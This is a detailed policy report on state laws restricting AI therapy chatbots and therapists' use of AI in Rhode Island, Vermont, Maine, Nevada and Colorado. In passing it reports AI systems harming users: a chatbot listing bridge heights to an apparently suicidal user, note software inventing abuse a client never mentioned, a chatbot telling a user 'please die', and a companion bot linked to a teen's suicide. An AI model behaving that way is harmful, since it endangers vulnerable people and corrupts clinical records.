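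Rhode Island's law requires written notice and consent when a therapist uses AI companions, or AI "designed to simulate emotional attachment, bonding, or dependency", in connection with a recorded or transcribed session. Oddly, a therapist who transcribes a session with ordinary note-taking software apparently needs no consent under this law, because that software does none of these things. The Illinois consent rule, by contrast, mainly covers note-taking. A separate Rhode Island statute signed in the same month, the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act, may fill part of the gap.

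Legislators left out the Illinois ban on detecting emotions, so software that searches transcripts for signs of suicidal thinking is not forbidden as such. They added a clause about clients who already use AI on their own, which therapists encounter increasingly often. A therapist may discuss that use and give advice about it, and must explain the software's risks and step in when the client's safety requires it.

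Vermont has the shortest rules for therapists. Professionals working within their scope of practice may use AI tools that comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, if they review and approve "any mental health services". The law has no separate lists of administrative and supplementary tasks, and no consent rule. It is unclear whether a therapist can approve a chatbot's conversations in advance, as one might approve a workbook, or must read them afterwards.

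It is also unclear which uses of AI would count as misconduct by a Vermont therapist. The law makes "the prohibited use of artificial intelligence" under the new section unprofessional conduct. But the section's only express prohibition applies to corporations and entities, while the clause about professionals permits AI use under certain conditions. A licensing board would have to infer that a therapist who fails to meet those conditions has engaged in a prohibited use. That inference is reasonable, but a therapist at risk of losing a licence would contest it.

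Vermont's legislators appear to have known that this part was unfinished. They told the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to report by 15 January 2027 on how to regulate mental health professionals' use of AI, with recommendations for legislation. Under the act, the council includes the Director of Professional Regulation, the head of the Board of Medical Practice and the attorney general, or people they designate.

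### Research and federally authorised products

All three states exempt research, as Illinois still does not, but their conditions vary.

Rhode Island's research exemption requires approval from a healthcare facility's institutional review board, the committee that checks the ethics of research on people. A psychology department with no hospital partner might therefore not qualify. The law also ties the exemption to federal rules on patient consent and the removal of identifying data.

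Vermont's exemption covers an "approved institutional review board or privacy board study" and cites a federal medical privacy regulation, which describes how a board may let researchers use health records without each patient's authorisation. A privacy board reviews how data is used and has no duty to ask whether a chatbot might harm a suicidal participant. Universities will nearly always need a full ethics review for other reasons, but a private company that uses no federal money may not. As worded, the exemption could cover a study that nobody has reviewed for safety.

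Maine exempts AI used solely within an approved research project, according to Orrick. The bill as Kuhn filed it also required compliance with all federal protections for human subjects.

The laws differ more sharply on digital therapeutics. Rhode Island exempts any AI tool that the FDA has "reviewed and cleared", or that another federal agency responsible for approving AI in health care has cleared. None of the chapter applies to an exempt tool, so a company may sell a cleared therapy chatbot directly to the public with no professional involved. The word "cleared" may be too narrow, because the FDA uses it for only one of its routes to market, but a court would probably still exempt a product that had passed a more demanding review.

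Vermont permits software that the FDA has "authorized, cleared, or approved", including digital therapeutics, but only when a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it. This exemption resembles the amendment that ATA Action, the telehealth lobby, sought in Illinois as its second choice. It helps a company whose depression app doctors prescribe, but not one that wants to sell the same app in an app store. Vermont defines mental health professionals so broadly, though, that a recommendation from a certified peer supporter would apparently be enough.

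Maine's original bill exempted AI treatments "authorized or reimbursed" under a programme of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run public insurance for older and poorer Americans. According to Orrick's summary, the enacted law also exempts treatments authorised by the US Department of Health and Human Services. The FDA is part of that department, so a maker of FDA-cleared software could argue that the exception covers its product, which the original wording would not have supported.

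Because Medicare and Medicaid programmes are exempt, AI therapy could first reach the people whom the bill's supporters most wanted to protect. Medicaid patients have low incomes and often struggle to find a therapist, and an insurer under pressure to save money might offer them software instead.

### What happens to a company that breaks the ban

Kuhn's original bill copied the Illinois penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which Maine's Department of Professional and Financial Regulation would have imposed after a hearing. But Lunner said the department has jurisdiction only over the people it licenses, not over the technology. A therapy app maker in California has no Maine licence, so the department would have had difficulty pursuing it.

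The amended bill solved this by dividing enforcement between the licensing boards and the attorney general. The boards deal with therapists who misuse AI. Legislators put the ban on companies offering AI therapy without a licensed professional in Title 10 of Maine's statutes, which covers commerce and trade, and tied it to the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act. Breaking the ban counts as an unfair trade practice in itself, so the attorney general can take a company to court without having to prove that it deceived anybody.

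Maine had used this method a year earlier. The section next to its therapy ban requires businesses to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot (Maine Legislature, *Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). According to the law firm Verrill (2025), each violation of that section carries a civil penalty of up to $1,000 under the Unfair Trade Practices Act. If the same limit applies to AI therapy, the maximum fine is a tenth of what Kuhn first proposed.

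Verrill also noted that consumers may sue for damages if they can show financial harm. Someone who paid for a subscription could probably show such harm. A person whose depression grew worse while using a free app would find it harder, even though the injury is greater. BillTrack50's summary mentions that clients can sue over harm caused by AI in therapy, but that right seems to be part of the rules for licensed professionals. The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note* on the final bill projected only a "minimal number" of new court cases.

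A company that breaks Vermont's law also violates the state's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general has the usual powers under that act, and private parties have "the same rights and remedies" as in other consumer cases. Private parties can therefore sue even if the attorney general has other priorities. The law also preserves every other legal claim, so a family could bring a wrongful death suit alongside a consumer claim.

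Rhode Island's ban is as broad as Illinois's, but the state has far less power to punish anyone who violates it. Its "Penalties" section applies the penalties of an existing health care confidentiality law, and only to breaches of the new law's confidentiality rules, which cover a therapist's records and a client's communications with a therapist. If a company offers AI therapy in violation of the ban, the law provides no fine, no private right of action and no link to consumer protection law.

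The state's Executive Office of Health and Human Services may investigate suspected violations and write rules to carry out the law's intent. But an agency normally cannot create a fine that legislators did not authorise, so an investigation might end with only a finding. The attorney general could still use general consumer protection law against a company that misled its customers, and a licensing board might discipline a therapist. A company that markets an AI therapist honestly would face the least legal risk, even though it is doing exactly what the ban forbids. Legislators may have assumed that the word "penalties" covered more than it does. They would need to amend the law to give the ban much force.

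### How Vermont's bill became a ban on the service

When Representatives Daisy Berbeco, Angela Arsenault and Monique Priestley introduced Vermont's H.816, its statement of purpose described a ban on offering or promoting any mental health service that used AI, even in part. The bill's text instead prohibited anyone from offering services "that represent artificial intelligence as providing therapeutic judgment, diagnosis, treatment, or therapeutic communication". The version the House passed kept that clause, which regulated what companies claimed about AI but not conversations with the AI itself.

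The House text had a more serious flaw in its definition of mental health services, which it limited to those "provided by a mental health professional". A chatbot working on its own is not a professional, so its services would not have met the definition, and the clause on representation would arguably not have applied to it. Read literally, the bill covered clinics that promoted their AI but not apps that had no clinician.

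The House version did contain detailed rules for therapists. As introduced, the bill barred them from using AI to interact directly with clients or to detect emotions, much as Illinois does. House members relaxed this to bar AI only from "independently" diagnosing, making therapeutic decisions or generating treatment plans. They also clarified that software for scoring a patient's risk could support a supervised clinician, and required consent before AI recorded identifiable therapy conversations.

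The Senate Committee on Health and Welfare then heard witnesses, and a conference committee of both chambers worked on the bill. The final text, published by the Vermont General Assembly with the earlier versions, differs from them in almost every important respect. It forbids companies to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" the services, and the definition no longer depends on who provides them. Its stated purpose is now to protect people from "psychological harm, including death by suicide", whereas the House's purpose clause was about clinical judgement, individual choice and responsible innovation.

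Legislators also removed most of the rules for therapists, along with the exemptions for religious counselling, informal peer support and general self-help resources. Vermont therefore lacks the self-help exemption, on which app makers in Illinois mainly rely. A self-help book or a recorded meditation is probably still allowed, because therapeutic communication requires an interaction. The maker of an app that replies to each user cannot use that argument and would have to claim instead that the app makes no therapeutic decisions.

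Churches may also have lost the clear protection they had under the House text. A pastor who counsels a parishioner through depression complies with the law only if "any other professional" includes clergy or the counselling is not clinical. The attorney general seems unlikely to bring a case over such counselling.

### What the witnesses argued

Maine had the fullest public debate of the three states. Kuhn mainly argued that mental health care is a regulated service and that licensing is pointless if the state lets anything provide therapy. The care provider Spurwink backed the bill in *Testimony in Support of LD 2082* (Farnham, 2026), and a supporter wrote in a Sun Journal opinion piece that Kuhn had drafted the bill with Spurwink and others. As in Illinois, then, an organisation that employs human clinicians helped write a rule that protects their work.

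The licensing argument supports treating chatbots and unqualified people alike, but it does not settle whether a chatbot is worse than no care, which is what many users would otherwise get. Kuhn acknowledged that some people turn to apps because they cannot find or afford a therapist, or because theirs is not available in the middle of the night. She said a person in crisis would do better to call 988, the national crisis line.

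That is a good answer for an emergency, but a crisis line does not provide a course of treatment for somebody with moderate anxiety and a six-month wait for an appointment. For such people, Kuhn argued that no app trained on sound research and overseen by clinicians existed yet. She cited a study in which researchers told a therapy chatbot that they had lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. The chatbot listed the bridges' heights without addressing the suicidal meaning of the question.

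Schirmer (2026, *LD 2082*), a social worker who had spent most of her career at a Portland clinic, supported the bill on behalf of patients like those she had served there, who were uninsured or underinsured and often in crisis. Opponents of such laws worry about the same patients, for the reason Kuhn gave. Both dangers can be real, and the choice between the two sides depends on how often chatbots help and how often they harm.

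The doubts in Maine came largely from within health care. Calder (2026), in *Testimony of Sarah Calder, MaineHealth*, took no position on the bill. She said the hospital system already used AI for documentation, data analysis and coordinating care, and feared that blanket restrictions would delay better tools. The bill allowed most of those uses, so her objection applies mainly to products that do not exist yet. The Maine Psychological Association also raised concerns about innovation and the shortage of clinicians, the Sun Journal reported, even though the ban reserves work for the association's members.

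Calder also objected that special rules for behavioural health might reinforce the stigma attached to it, and she asked how it differed from the rest of medicine. One difference is that in psychotherapy the conversation is itself much of the treatment, so software that converses can take the clinician's place in a way that software for reading X-rays does not. This is a weaker justification for the paperwork rules, since automating a therapist's notes is not obviously more dangerous than automating a surgeon's.

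Lunner's department supported the bill but had cautioned Kuhn against hurried rules that might stifle innovation. It was also glad that the bill did not require the licensing boards to write regulations, because their members are not experts in AI and would probably have to wait for national standards. As a result, Maine therapists must interpret terms such as "therapeutic communication" without official guidance.

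Kuhn told the committee that it could pass either the rules for therapists or the ban on apps without the other, and she warned that no court had tested such a ban against the First Amendment. The committee kept both parts. FastDemocracy's *HP 1397, An Act To Regulate The Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the House passed the bill on 7 April on its consent calendar, a procedure for measures to which nobody objects, and the Senate passed it the same day. Teladoc Health, the insurer Cigna and ATA Action had all submitted testimony.

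Maine House Democrats promised in *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* that under the bill, chatbots "such as ChatGPT" could not replace live, in-person therapists. The law does not go that far, because Maine residents may still confide in ChatGPT instead of seeing a therapist. It does stop companies from offering therapy without a professional and therapists from delegating it to AI.

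Vermont's committees heard mostly from professional associations and state officials. The General Assembly's witness list includes the social workers' association, the medical society, the psychological association, a community mental health agency and the officials who regulate professions. It includes no technology companies or insurers.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Rhode Island asked for amendments to the state's bill. Its *Testimony on 26-S 2197* (2026), given on 24 March, praised the aim of regulating AI in mental health care and strongly supported informed consent, citing the risks of bias, inappropriate guidance and breaches of confidentiality. Senators settled the final text two months later. Their consent rule covers AI companions but not the ordinary software that records what clients tell their therapists, where a breach of confidentiality is at least as likely.

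## Nevada: limits on how AI systems are programmed and described

Nevada enacted the first of the seven laws, Assembly Bill 406. Governor Joe Lombardo signed it on 5 June 2025, two months before Illinois acted, and it took effect on 1 July. Whether a company breaks the law depends on how it built and describes its AI system. Unlike the Illinois law, it has no rule that only a licensed professional may provide therapy to the public.

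The final text of the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has separate rules for public schools, companies that provide AI systems, and mental health practitioners.

| Who is bound | What they may not do | What they may still do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public schools | Use AI to do the mental health work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker | Use AI for administration, or as the state education department's policy permits | None stated |
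| AI providers | Present AI as able to provide professional mental health care, or offer AI "specifically programmed" to provide it | Advertise self-help products; offer tools for practitioners' administrative work | Civil penalty of up to $15,000 per violation |
| Practitioners | Use AI in connection with providing care directly to a patient | Use AI for administration, checking its billing output and session notes | Discipline by the licensing board |

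Short accounts tend to omit these differences. Only AI providers and people who falsely present themselves as qualified therapists can owe the civil penalty. But Adams (2025), in *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?*, a fact check for The Nevada Independent, answered "Yes" and wrote that anyone who violates the law faces the penalty.

### What companies may not claim or build

An AI provider is anyone who operates or provides an AI system. A provider may not state or imply that its system can deliver professional mental or behavioural health care, that users can obtain such care by talking to it, or that the system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. This rule covers the company's own advertising, but it covers what the chatbot tells users only if the company "knowingly" caused or programmed the statement. If a cooking chatbot unexpectedly tells a user "I'm your therapist now,"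 its maker has probably not broken the law. The maker would be in a weaker position if users had reported the same reply a hundred times and the maker had done nothing about it.

The law also covers implied claims, including those made through an "avatar or embodiment". An app with an avatar called Dr Calm, shown sitting in a consulting room, would be hard to defend even if its terms of service included a disclaimer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised companies to review their contracts and disclaimers as well as their marketing.

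Nevada also prohibits providers from letting anyone in the state use an AI system that is "specifically programmed to provide a service or experience" that would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. The ban applies even if the system is honestly labeled or free. The law has no exception for a chatbot that a psychologist supervises, that the FDA has cleared or that a university is testing. For chatbots built to treat people, Nevada's law is therefore at least as strict as Illinois's.

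Professional care means services that practitioners typically provide for the "diagnosis, treatment or prevention" of mental illnesses or emotional or behavioural disorders. This is narrower than the Illinois definition, which covers any service meant to improve mental health. But "prevention" could still cover some wellness products, such as a chatbot that an employer offers to healthy staff to prevent depression.

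The self-help exemption protects "any advertisement, statement or representation" about a self-help product that does not purport to offer professional care, but it does not mention offering the product itself. A company could therefore advertise a "mood coach" lawfully and still break the law by building it to treat panic attacks. The company would argue that legislators would not have protected advertising for a product they meant to ban. If a court agreed, companies could keep many therapy chatbots outside the law by avoiding the word "therapy".

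Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in New Savanna's *States regulating of AIs for mental health* (2025), objected to the law's very broad definition of AI. Like the Illinois definition, it covers ordinary machine learning, so Ball expected trouble for companies that market older systems, such as software that detects stress or substance abuse. His concern is reasonable, because detecting a disorder is close to diagnosing it and the exemption for practitioners' tools covers only administrative work.

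The Division of Public and Behavioral Health enforces the rules for companies. It may investigate and then bring an action to recover the penalty, whereas the Illinois department can impose a fine itself after a hearing. The law gives injured users no express right to sue and, like the Illinois act, does not specify how to count violations. Wilson Sonsini pointed out that practising certain professions without a licence was already a crime in Nevada, and that using AI creates no exception.

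The Division must also publish guidance for the public on how to find a licensed practitioner and where to get free or low-cost help in a crisis. The guidance must include best practices for people who use AI, or might use it, when seeking relief from a mental health condition. The law sets no deadline for any of this.

Ball accused Nevada's legislators of "simply pretending" that AI in mental health care does not exist, but the guidance the law requires shows that they knew people were using it. His complaint is fairer when applied to the law's rules for developers, which do not specify what a chatbot should do when a user is in distress.

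### General-purpose chatbots and the "specifically programmed" test

Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that panic attacks keep her off the bus. The chatbot explains that avoiding buses can make the fear worse and draws up a plan that starts with one stop and builds up to the whole route. A psychologist who did this for a patient would be providing treatment. But the chatbot's maker has probably not broken the second prohibition, because it built the system to answer questions on any subject. The maker of an app built to treat panic would be breaking the law if the app gave her the same plan.

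The test is easier to apply than one based on each conversation, and it doesn't make companies liable just because a user brings up a personal problem. But it has little to do with risk, because bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot is no safer for the woman than bad advice from a therapy app.

Many of the state laws do not cover chatbots like ChatGPT, which companies do not explicitly market for therapy, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. In Nevada, marketing can be evidence of what a company built its system to do, but a company that built a therapy chatbot and sold it as an all-purpose assistant would still break the law. A summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) omits the word "specifically" from Nevada's prohibition, which makes it look broader than it is.

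"Programmed" doesn't describe large language models well. Developers train a model on large amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour through further training and written instructions, without programming each reply. If a company hired psychologists to train its general-purpose chatbot to respond better to people with depression, the state could call that specific programming. The company would answer that the system as a whole is still general-purpose. The company has the better argument, since the law refers to a system that is specifically programmed, not to one with some specific training. Even so, a cautious company might avoid the training, and its chatbot might be less safe as a result.

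A separate "therapy mode" inside a general-purpose chatbot would be much riskier. The company could argue that the rule on programming doesn't cover a mode, because it mentions only the system, while the rule on claims mentions any "component" or "feature" of a system. But a court could treat the mode as its own system, and the name would probably break the rule on claims anyway.

Many apps run on a language model that another company supplies. An app maker that instructs such a model to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy is offering a specifically programmed system. The supplier probably is not, because it offers the same model for any use.

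### What practitioners may use AI for

The rules for practitioners cover psychiatrists, psychologists, independent and clinical social workers, psychiatric nurses with a master's degree, family therapists, and several kinds of counsellor. They also cover people who counsel patients as part of their training for these professions. Family doctors are not on the list, even if they treat depression.

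Practitioners may not use AI "in connection with" providing care directly to a patient, except for administrative support. This includes scheduling, billing, managing records, analysing operational data and organising session notes, but other administrative tasks are also allowed.

In *AI regulation in Nevada*, its guidance for members, the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers lists research and "idea generation" as permitted uses and advises that AI may assist with therapy, assessment and diagnosis as long as a human performs them. The wording of the law gives little support for this reading. A therapist who enters a patient's history into a chatbot and asks which treatment to try is using AI in connection with that patient's care, and choosing a treatment is not an administrative task. Illinois law, by contrast, expressly allows AI to draft a treatment plan for a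 professional to review.

When AI produces billing information or session notes, the practitioner must independently review their accuracy. To explain why, Kyle Hillman, the Nevada chapter's executive director, told senators about a clinician who typed one sentence saying that a client had talked about their father. He said the software then wrote notes describing abuse that the client had never mentioned (Nevada Legislature, *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Education*, 2025).

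Practitioners must also follow existing privacy law when they use AI. AB 406 does not require them to get the client's consent, even for software that listens to a session, though NASW-NV strongly encourages its members to get it.

### Public schools

Public schools, including charter schools, may not use AI to perform the mental health duties of their counsellors, psychologists and social workers. This ban does not cover private schools, but the rules for AI providers apply to any product their pupils use.

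The law requires the Department of Education to write a policy on how school staff may use AI "while providing therapy, counseling or other mental or behavioral health services". Staff may use AI for administration and in line with that policy, so the department can allow uses beyond administration.

The department did not use that freedom. On 8 April 2026, nine months after the law took effect, it issued its policy in a two-page memo by the state superintendent, *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel* (Wakefield, 2026). Counsellors may use AI to transcribe recorded notes, if they check the transcript for accuracy, or to turn a long meeting into a list of tasks. They may not use it to judge whether a pupil's journal sounds angry or depressed, to score a pupil's risk of self-harm or to generate advice for a pupil. The first two restrictions resemble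 Illinois's ban on detecting emotions, but AB 406 itself contains no such ban. The memo makes no exception for risk scores that a counsellor then checks.

The policy also had to include a way for the department to examine whether AI tools are accurate and effective. Wakefield left most of that work to school districts and charter schools. Each must keep its own registry of approved tools, check them against privacy and security requirements, and make its records available for audit. Staff must report bias or errors they notice. Schools therefore do not have to wait for the state to approve each product, but the memo describes no accuracy test that a tool must pass before schools adopt it.

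More rules for schools may follow. In March, a legislative committee heard calls for laws on pupils' data and on AI training for teachers and students (Lyle, 2026, *Hurry up, but don’t rush*).

### How the bill changed

Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, which argues that the law could deny people useful care, says the bill was "initially framed" as a narrow ban on AI counselling in schools. The bill may have been presented that way, but the version that the Nevada Legislature published on 11 March 2025 was broader and already had both prohibitions for AI providers, the limits on practitioners and the $15,000 penalty.

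The bill's other provisions made it look like a school bill. Assemblymember Jovan Jackson's original text would also have required schools to hold mental health assemblies every three months. It would have excused absences for bereavement, distress over bullying and mental health treatment, and protected some pupils with good grades from losing credit over missed days. The bill went to the education committee in each chamber. In April the Assembly removed the sections unrelated to AI, as the Nevada Legislature's first reprint shows, and let school staff use AI for administration. The remaining text was mostly about mental health care outside schools.

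NASW-NV says its members helped draft the language, and its lobbyist, Tess Opferman, presented the bill to the Senate committee on 7 May. Hillman, who also worked on the Illinois bill, told senators that similar legislation was advancing there and that a Republican had introduced a similar bill in Louisiana.

At the hearing, Opferman and Hillman used two examples from the Illinois campaign that did not match the bill's scope well. One was the 14-year-old's suicide, which involved a companion chatbot from Character.AI, and the other was the "please die" reply from Google's general-purpose chatbot. Yet Hillman assured senators that people could still use AI as "friend bots or companion bots or wellness bots". The law would apply to such products only if their makers presented them as professional care or built them to provide it.

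Some of the other assurances went further than the law's text. Opferman told the committee that research with chatbots could continue, but the law has no research exemption for a trial in which people in Nevada use a chatbot built to treat them. Jackson said that practitioners could keep using AI as a tool as it improved, but they may use it only for administration, however good it becomes.

Reason Foundation noted that technology trade associations were absent from the hearing. But Opferman had accepted a new definition of AI from one of them, TechNet, and its proposal to define a provider as someone who "operates or provides" a system instead of someone who "owns, operates or controls" one. A parent company that only owns an AI system therefore has a better argument that the law does not bind it.

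The committee's chair, Angela Taylor, supported the bill but worried about timing. Nevada's legislature meets in regular session every two years, so if a useful product appeared six months later, residents might have to wait another year and a half for a change in the law. Tom Clark of the Nevada Association of School Boards suggested allowing AI that a federal agency or national association had recommended as safe. Citizen Portal's *Senate committee approves limits on AI use* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the committee's next meeting, reports that Jackson rejected Clark's amendment. According to the summary, the amendment would have let practitioners use approved tools but would not have let companies sell them directly to the public.

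The Senate also added the education department's policy and narrowed the duty to review AI output, which had originally covered scheduling and every other administrative task. It dropped an exemption for faith-based counselling by clergy, which Hillman had described to the committee as part of the bill. Clergy may still counsel people, because the law forbids unlicensed people only from presenting themselves as qualified to provide professional care. But the forbidden titles include "counselor" and similar terms, so a pastor who advertises as a "pastoral counselor" has lost some protection.

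The Assembly passed the bill 42 to 0 on 22 April, and the Senate passed an amended version 20 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes on 29 May, according to Open States' *AB 406* (2025). Robin Titus, a family doctor, cast the only Senate vote against the bill, according to the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Makes various changes relating to health* (2025). She had also cast the only vote against it in committee. She objected to making practitioners review AI-generated billing records, since practitioners are often not present where the billing is done.

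## Colorado: supervised use by therapists and limits on company claims

Colorado limits how therapists may use AI and what companies may say about it. Unlike Nevada, it has no rule on how a company programs a chatbot. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) on 3 June, and the act took effect on 12 August. The rules for therapists are in the licensing statute and apply to anyone who may lawfully practise psychotherapy. Consumer protection law contains the rules on claims, which apply to everyone, including companies that employ no therapists.

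Until May, the bill also contained a ban on offering therapy, similar to the one in Illinois. Senators removed the ban a week before the session ended, but some later descriptions of the law still include it.

### What therapists may do with AI

The rules for therapists cover psychologists, social workers, counsellors, family therapists and addiction counsellors, along with candidates for those credentials and the unlicensed psychotherapists Colorado regulates. They also cover any "other individual lawfully permitted" to provide psychotherapy, which seems to include psychiatrists. But the clause on discipline applies only to people who hold a credential under the mental health statute, so only the medical board, if anyone, could discipline a psychiatrist who broke the rules. The mental health boards can fine the people they license up to $5,000 per violation, according to the final fiscal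 note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1195* (2026).

A therapist may let AI conduct therapeutic communication with a client only during "synchronous, real-time interaction" between the therapist, the client and the AI. For example, if a client dreads phoning her mother, her therapist can have a chatbot play the mother during a video session while the client rehearses the call. The therapist may not assign her the same exercise to do alone that evening, even if he reads the transcript afterwards, unless the chatbot qualifies as an exempt wellness tool. A therapist who only watches the exercise silently would probably not comply, because the act requires "active participation" between client and professional.

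This rule is looser than Illinois's, which bans such conversations altogether, and stricter than Rhode Island's, which apparently lets an existing patient use a chatbot alone. Colorado's bill originally contained the Illinois rule, but Representative Gretchen Rydin, one of the bill's sponsors, replaced it with the real-time rule on 13 April through the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2026).

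ATA Action (2026), the telehealth lobby, told senators that the real-time rule "eliminates the very use cases where AI can deliver the most value", meaning support between sessions, particularly for patients in rural areas. The objection has merit, since a chatbot that needs a therapist present saves the therapist no time. But the rule also prevents chatbots from giving bad advice when no therapist is there to correct it.

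The lobby compared directing a patient to a "clinically validated" AI tool with prescribing medication. Its proposed amendment required an established relationship, written consent and a professional with the final say over diagnosis and treatment, but it did not require any validation. Senators did not adopt it and instead tightened the rule by adding the definition that excludes later review.

The remaining rules for therapists are closer to those in other states:

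- AI may draft treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations, but the therapist must review and approve them.
- AI may record or transcribe a session only if the client has received written notice of its purpose and consented in writing. One consent lasts until the purpose or manner of use materially changes, and a therapist may not turn away a client who refuses.
- AI may handle administrative and supplementary support, including mood scales and intake questionnaires, if the therapist takes responsibility for reviewing the output.
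- Therapists must give clients written information about the act's limits on AI at the first contact. The duty has no exception for therapists who never use AI.

The duty to review output covers even appointment reminders, which Nevada's legislators had removed from a similar duty in their own bill.

Colorado also allows research, which Illinois does not. A professional may help develop or test an AI system in a study overseen by a federally registered ethics board, provided nobody offers the system to consumers or uses it for psychotherapy outside the study. The exemption doesn't require a hospital partner, so a university psychology department could run a trial without one.

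### What companies may not claim

The consumer protection rules apply to words in the "advertising, interface, or outputs" of an AI system. No one may use those words to imply that a licensed, registered or certified therapist provides or endorses the output, or that the output is equivalent to such a therapist's services. They also may not claim that the system provides psychotherapy, or that it protects users' data in a way comparable to a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

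The act makes no exception for true claims. Even if a company's chatbot matched human therapists in a good trial, the company would risk breaking the law by advertising the chatbot as equivalent to a therapist.

The confidentiality rule would originally have stopped a company from describing users' data as confidential at all, even if it encrypted the data and never shared them. Under the final wording, a company can probably say "we encrypt your messages," but it cannot say "as private as your therapist's office."

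The act covers outputs, so it applies to what a chatbot tells its users as well as what the company prints in its advertisements. Nevada holds a company responsible for such statements only if it "knowingly" caused or programmed them, but Colorado's act does not include that word. Under Colorado's act, a person must not "use" a prohibited term, so a company could argue that it has not used a term its model produced unprompted. The attorney general could reply that the company chose to put the model's output in front of customers. That reply seems stronger, because the reference to outputs would otherwise add little.

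The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), describes a prohibited claim as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The attorney general or a district attorney may seek a civil penalty, which the Colorado Legislative Council Staff put at up to $20,000 per violation. That is more than the maximum in Nevada, Illinois or Tennessee. A Senate committee also made a breach of the real-time rule a deceptive trade practice, which would have exposed therapists to the same penalty, but senators removed that clause on the floor two days later.

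### How the ban on offering therapy disappeared

The introduced bill said that no person may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" psychotherapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a regulated professional conducts it. The clause remained when the House passed the bill 62 to 0 on 16 April. By then, Rydin's amendment had moved it from licensing law to consumer protection law and added another, which said an AI system "must not provide, direct, guide" psychotherapy or counselling unless a professional took part in real time.

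| Subject | Introduced, 11 February | Passed by the House, 16 April | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering psychotherapy without a professional | Forbidden | Forbidden | No rule |
| AI conversations with a therapist's clients | Forbidden | Allowed if the therapist takes part in real time | Same, and later review does not count |
| Detecting emotions | Forbidden to therapists | No rule | No rule |
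| Calling users' data confidential | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it suggests a therapist's confidentiality |
| FDA products | No mention | FDA-approved products exempt if they do not diagnose or treat disorders | More kinds of FDA decision count, on the same condition |

On 6 May Senator Judy Amabile, another sponsor, introduced amendment L.013, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), which replaced both clauses with a provision on therapists' liability. The committee adopted it without objection about a minute later, according to the official hearing record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1195* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 33 to 2 on 11 May, and the House accepted the changes the next day.

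The hearing record contains no explanation for the deletion. ATA Action did not request it in its letter. SonderMind, a Colorado company with more than 5,800 therapists in the state and its own mental health chatbot, urged senators to adopt L.013 and two other amendments. In testimony filed with ATA Action's letter, SonderMind's general counsel, Carmen Feldman, listed the changes the company had helped negotiate, but did not include the deletion.

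The best available evidence is Citizen Portal's *Colorado panel advances bill to keep AI from replacing licensed psychotherapists* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, which reports that the three amendments responded to hospitals, insurers and technology companies. Technology companies had good reason to object because the House text prohibited AI systems from providing "counseling", which a general-purpose chatbot arguably does when it gives a user advice about a divorce.

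The clauses also had drafting faults. After Rydin moved the ban, it required professionals to conduct psychotherapy "in accordance with this section", but the section was now about advertising. The additional clause put its duty on the AI system and did not say which person or company would be liable. Senators could have fixed both faults, so the faults alone do not explain why they removed everything. The free speech challenge to Colorado's conversion therapy law, *Chiles v. Salazar*, may also have made them cautious, though this is a guess.

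The replacement provision on liability is narrower than Feldman suggested. She told senators that therapists would not be liable for bugs or data breaches caused by an AI developer. The text says only that "nothing in this section" makes them liable for such defects, and the section concerns consumer protection. A patient could still sue a therapist for negligently choosing a bad tool.

After the deletion, a company that offers an AI therapy chatbot directly to people in Colorado can break this act only through the claims it makes. The state could still argue under older law that the company practises psychotherapy without authority. But the company would point out that the older law defines psychotherapy as something that happens "in a professional relationship" and requires courts to read that definition "in its narrowest sense".

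The sponsors still described the bill as broader than it was. Two days after the committee removed the ban, Senator Kyle Mullica told the Senate that people receiving therapy in Colorado would get it from a licensed professional. The Center Square's *Colorado Senate OKs limits on AI in healthcare, youth issues* reported his remarks and called the bill a "near-total ban of AI in therapy". After Polis signed it, Rydin said in a joint release on the Colorado House Democrats' website that it prohibited "the use of AI to independently provide therapy to a patient". That is broadly true of AI that therapists use, but not of apps that companies sell to the public.

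Official documents added to the confusion. Colorado printed the summary of the introduced bill at the front of later versions, so the text after the Senate's amendments still opens with a description of the deleted ban, along with a note that the summary is out of date. The final fiscal note, written after the signing, says that the bill makes it unlawful to provide psychotherapy without proper licensure. The same sentence appears in the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's March note on the introduced bill, so the analyst probably carried it over.

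Colorado bans therapists from delegating some tasks to AI and companies from making some claims, but it does not ban AI therapy chatbots. Its rules for companies are much closer to Tennessee's than to Illinois's. Vermont's legislators went the opposite way, turning a rule about claims into a ban on the service.

### The other bill, HB26-1139

A second Colorado bill would have regulated the companies more directly. The same House committee approved both it and HB26-1195 on the same day in March, and Colorado House Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI in Health Care Pass Committee* (2026) presented the two as a pair. The bills overlapped, but their supporters did not treat them as competing proposals.

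As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) treated a company as practising psychotherapy without authority if its AI claimed to be a mental health provider or delivered psychotherapy without professional oversight. Because of a drafting error, the second test literally required oversight by somebody "who is not licensed".

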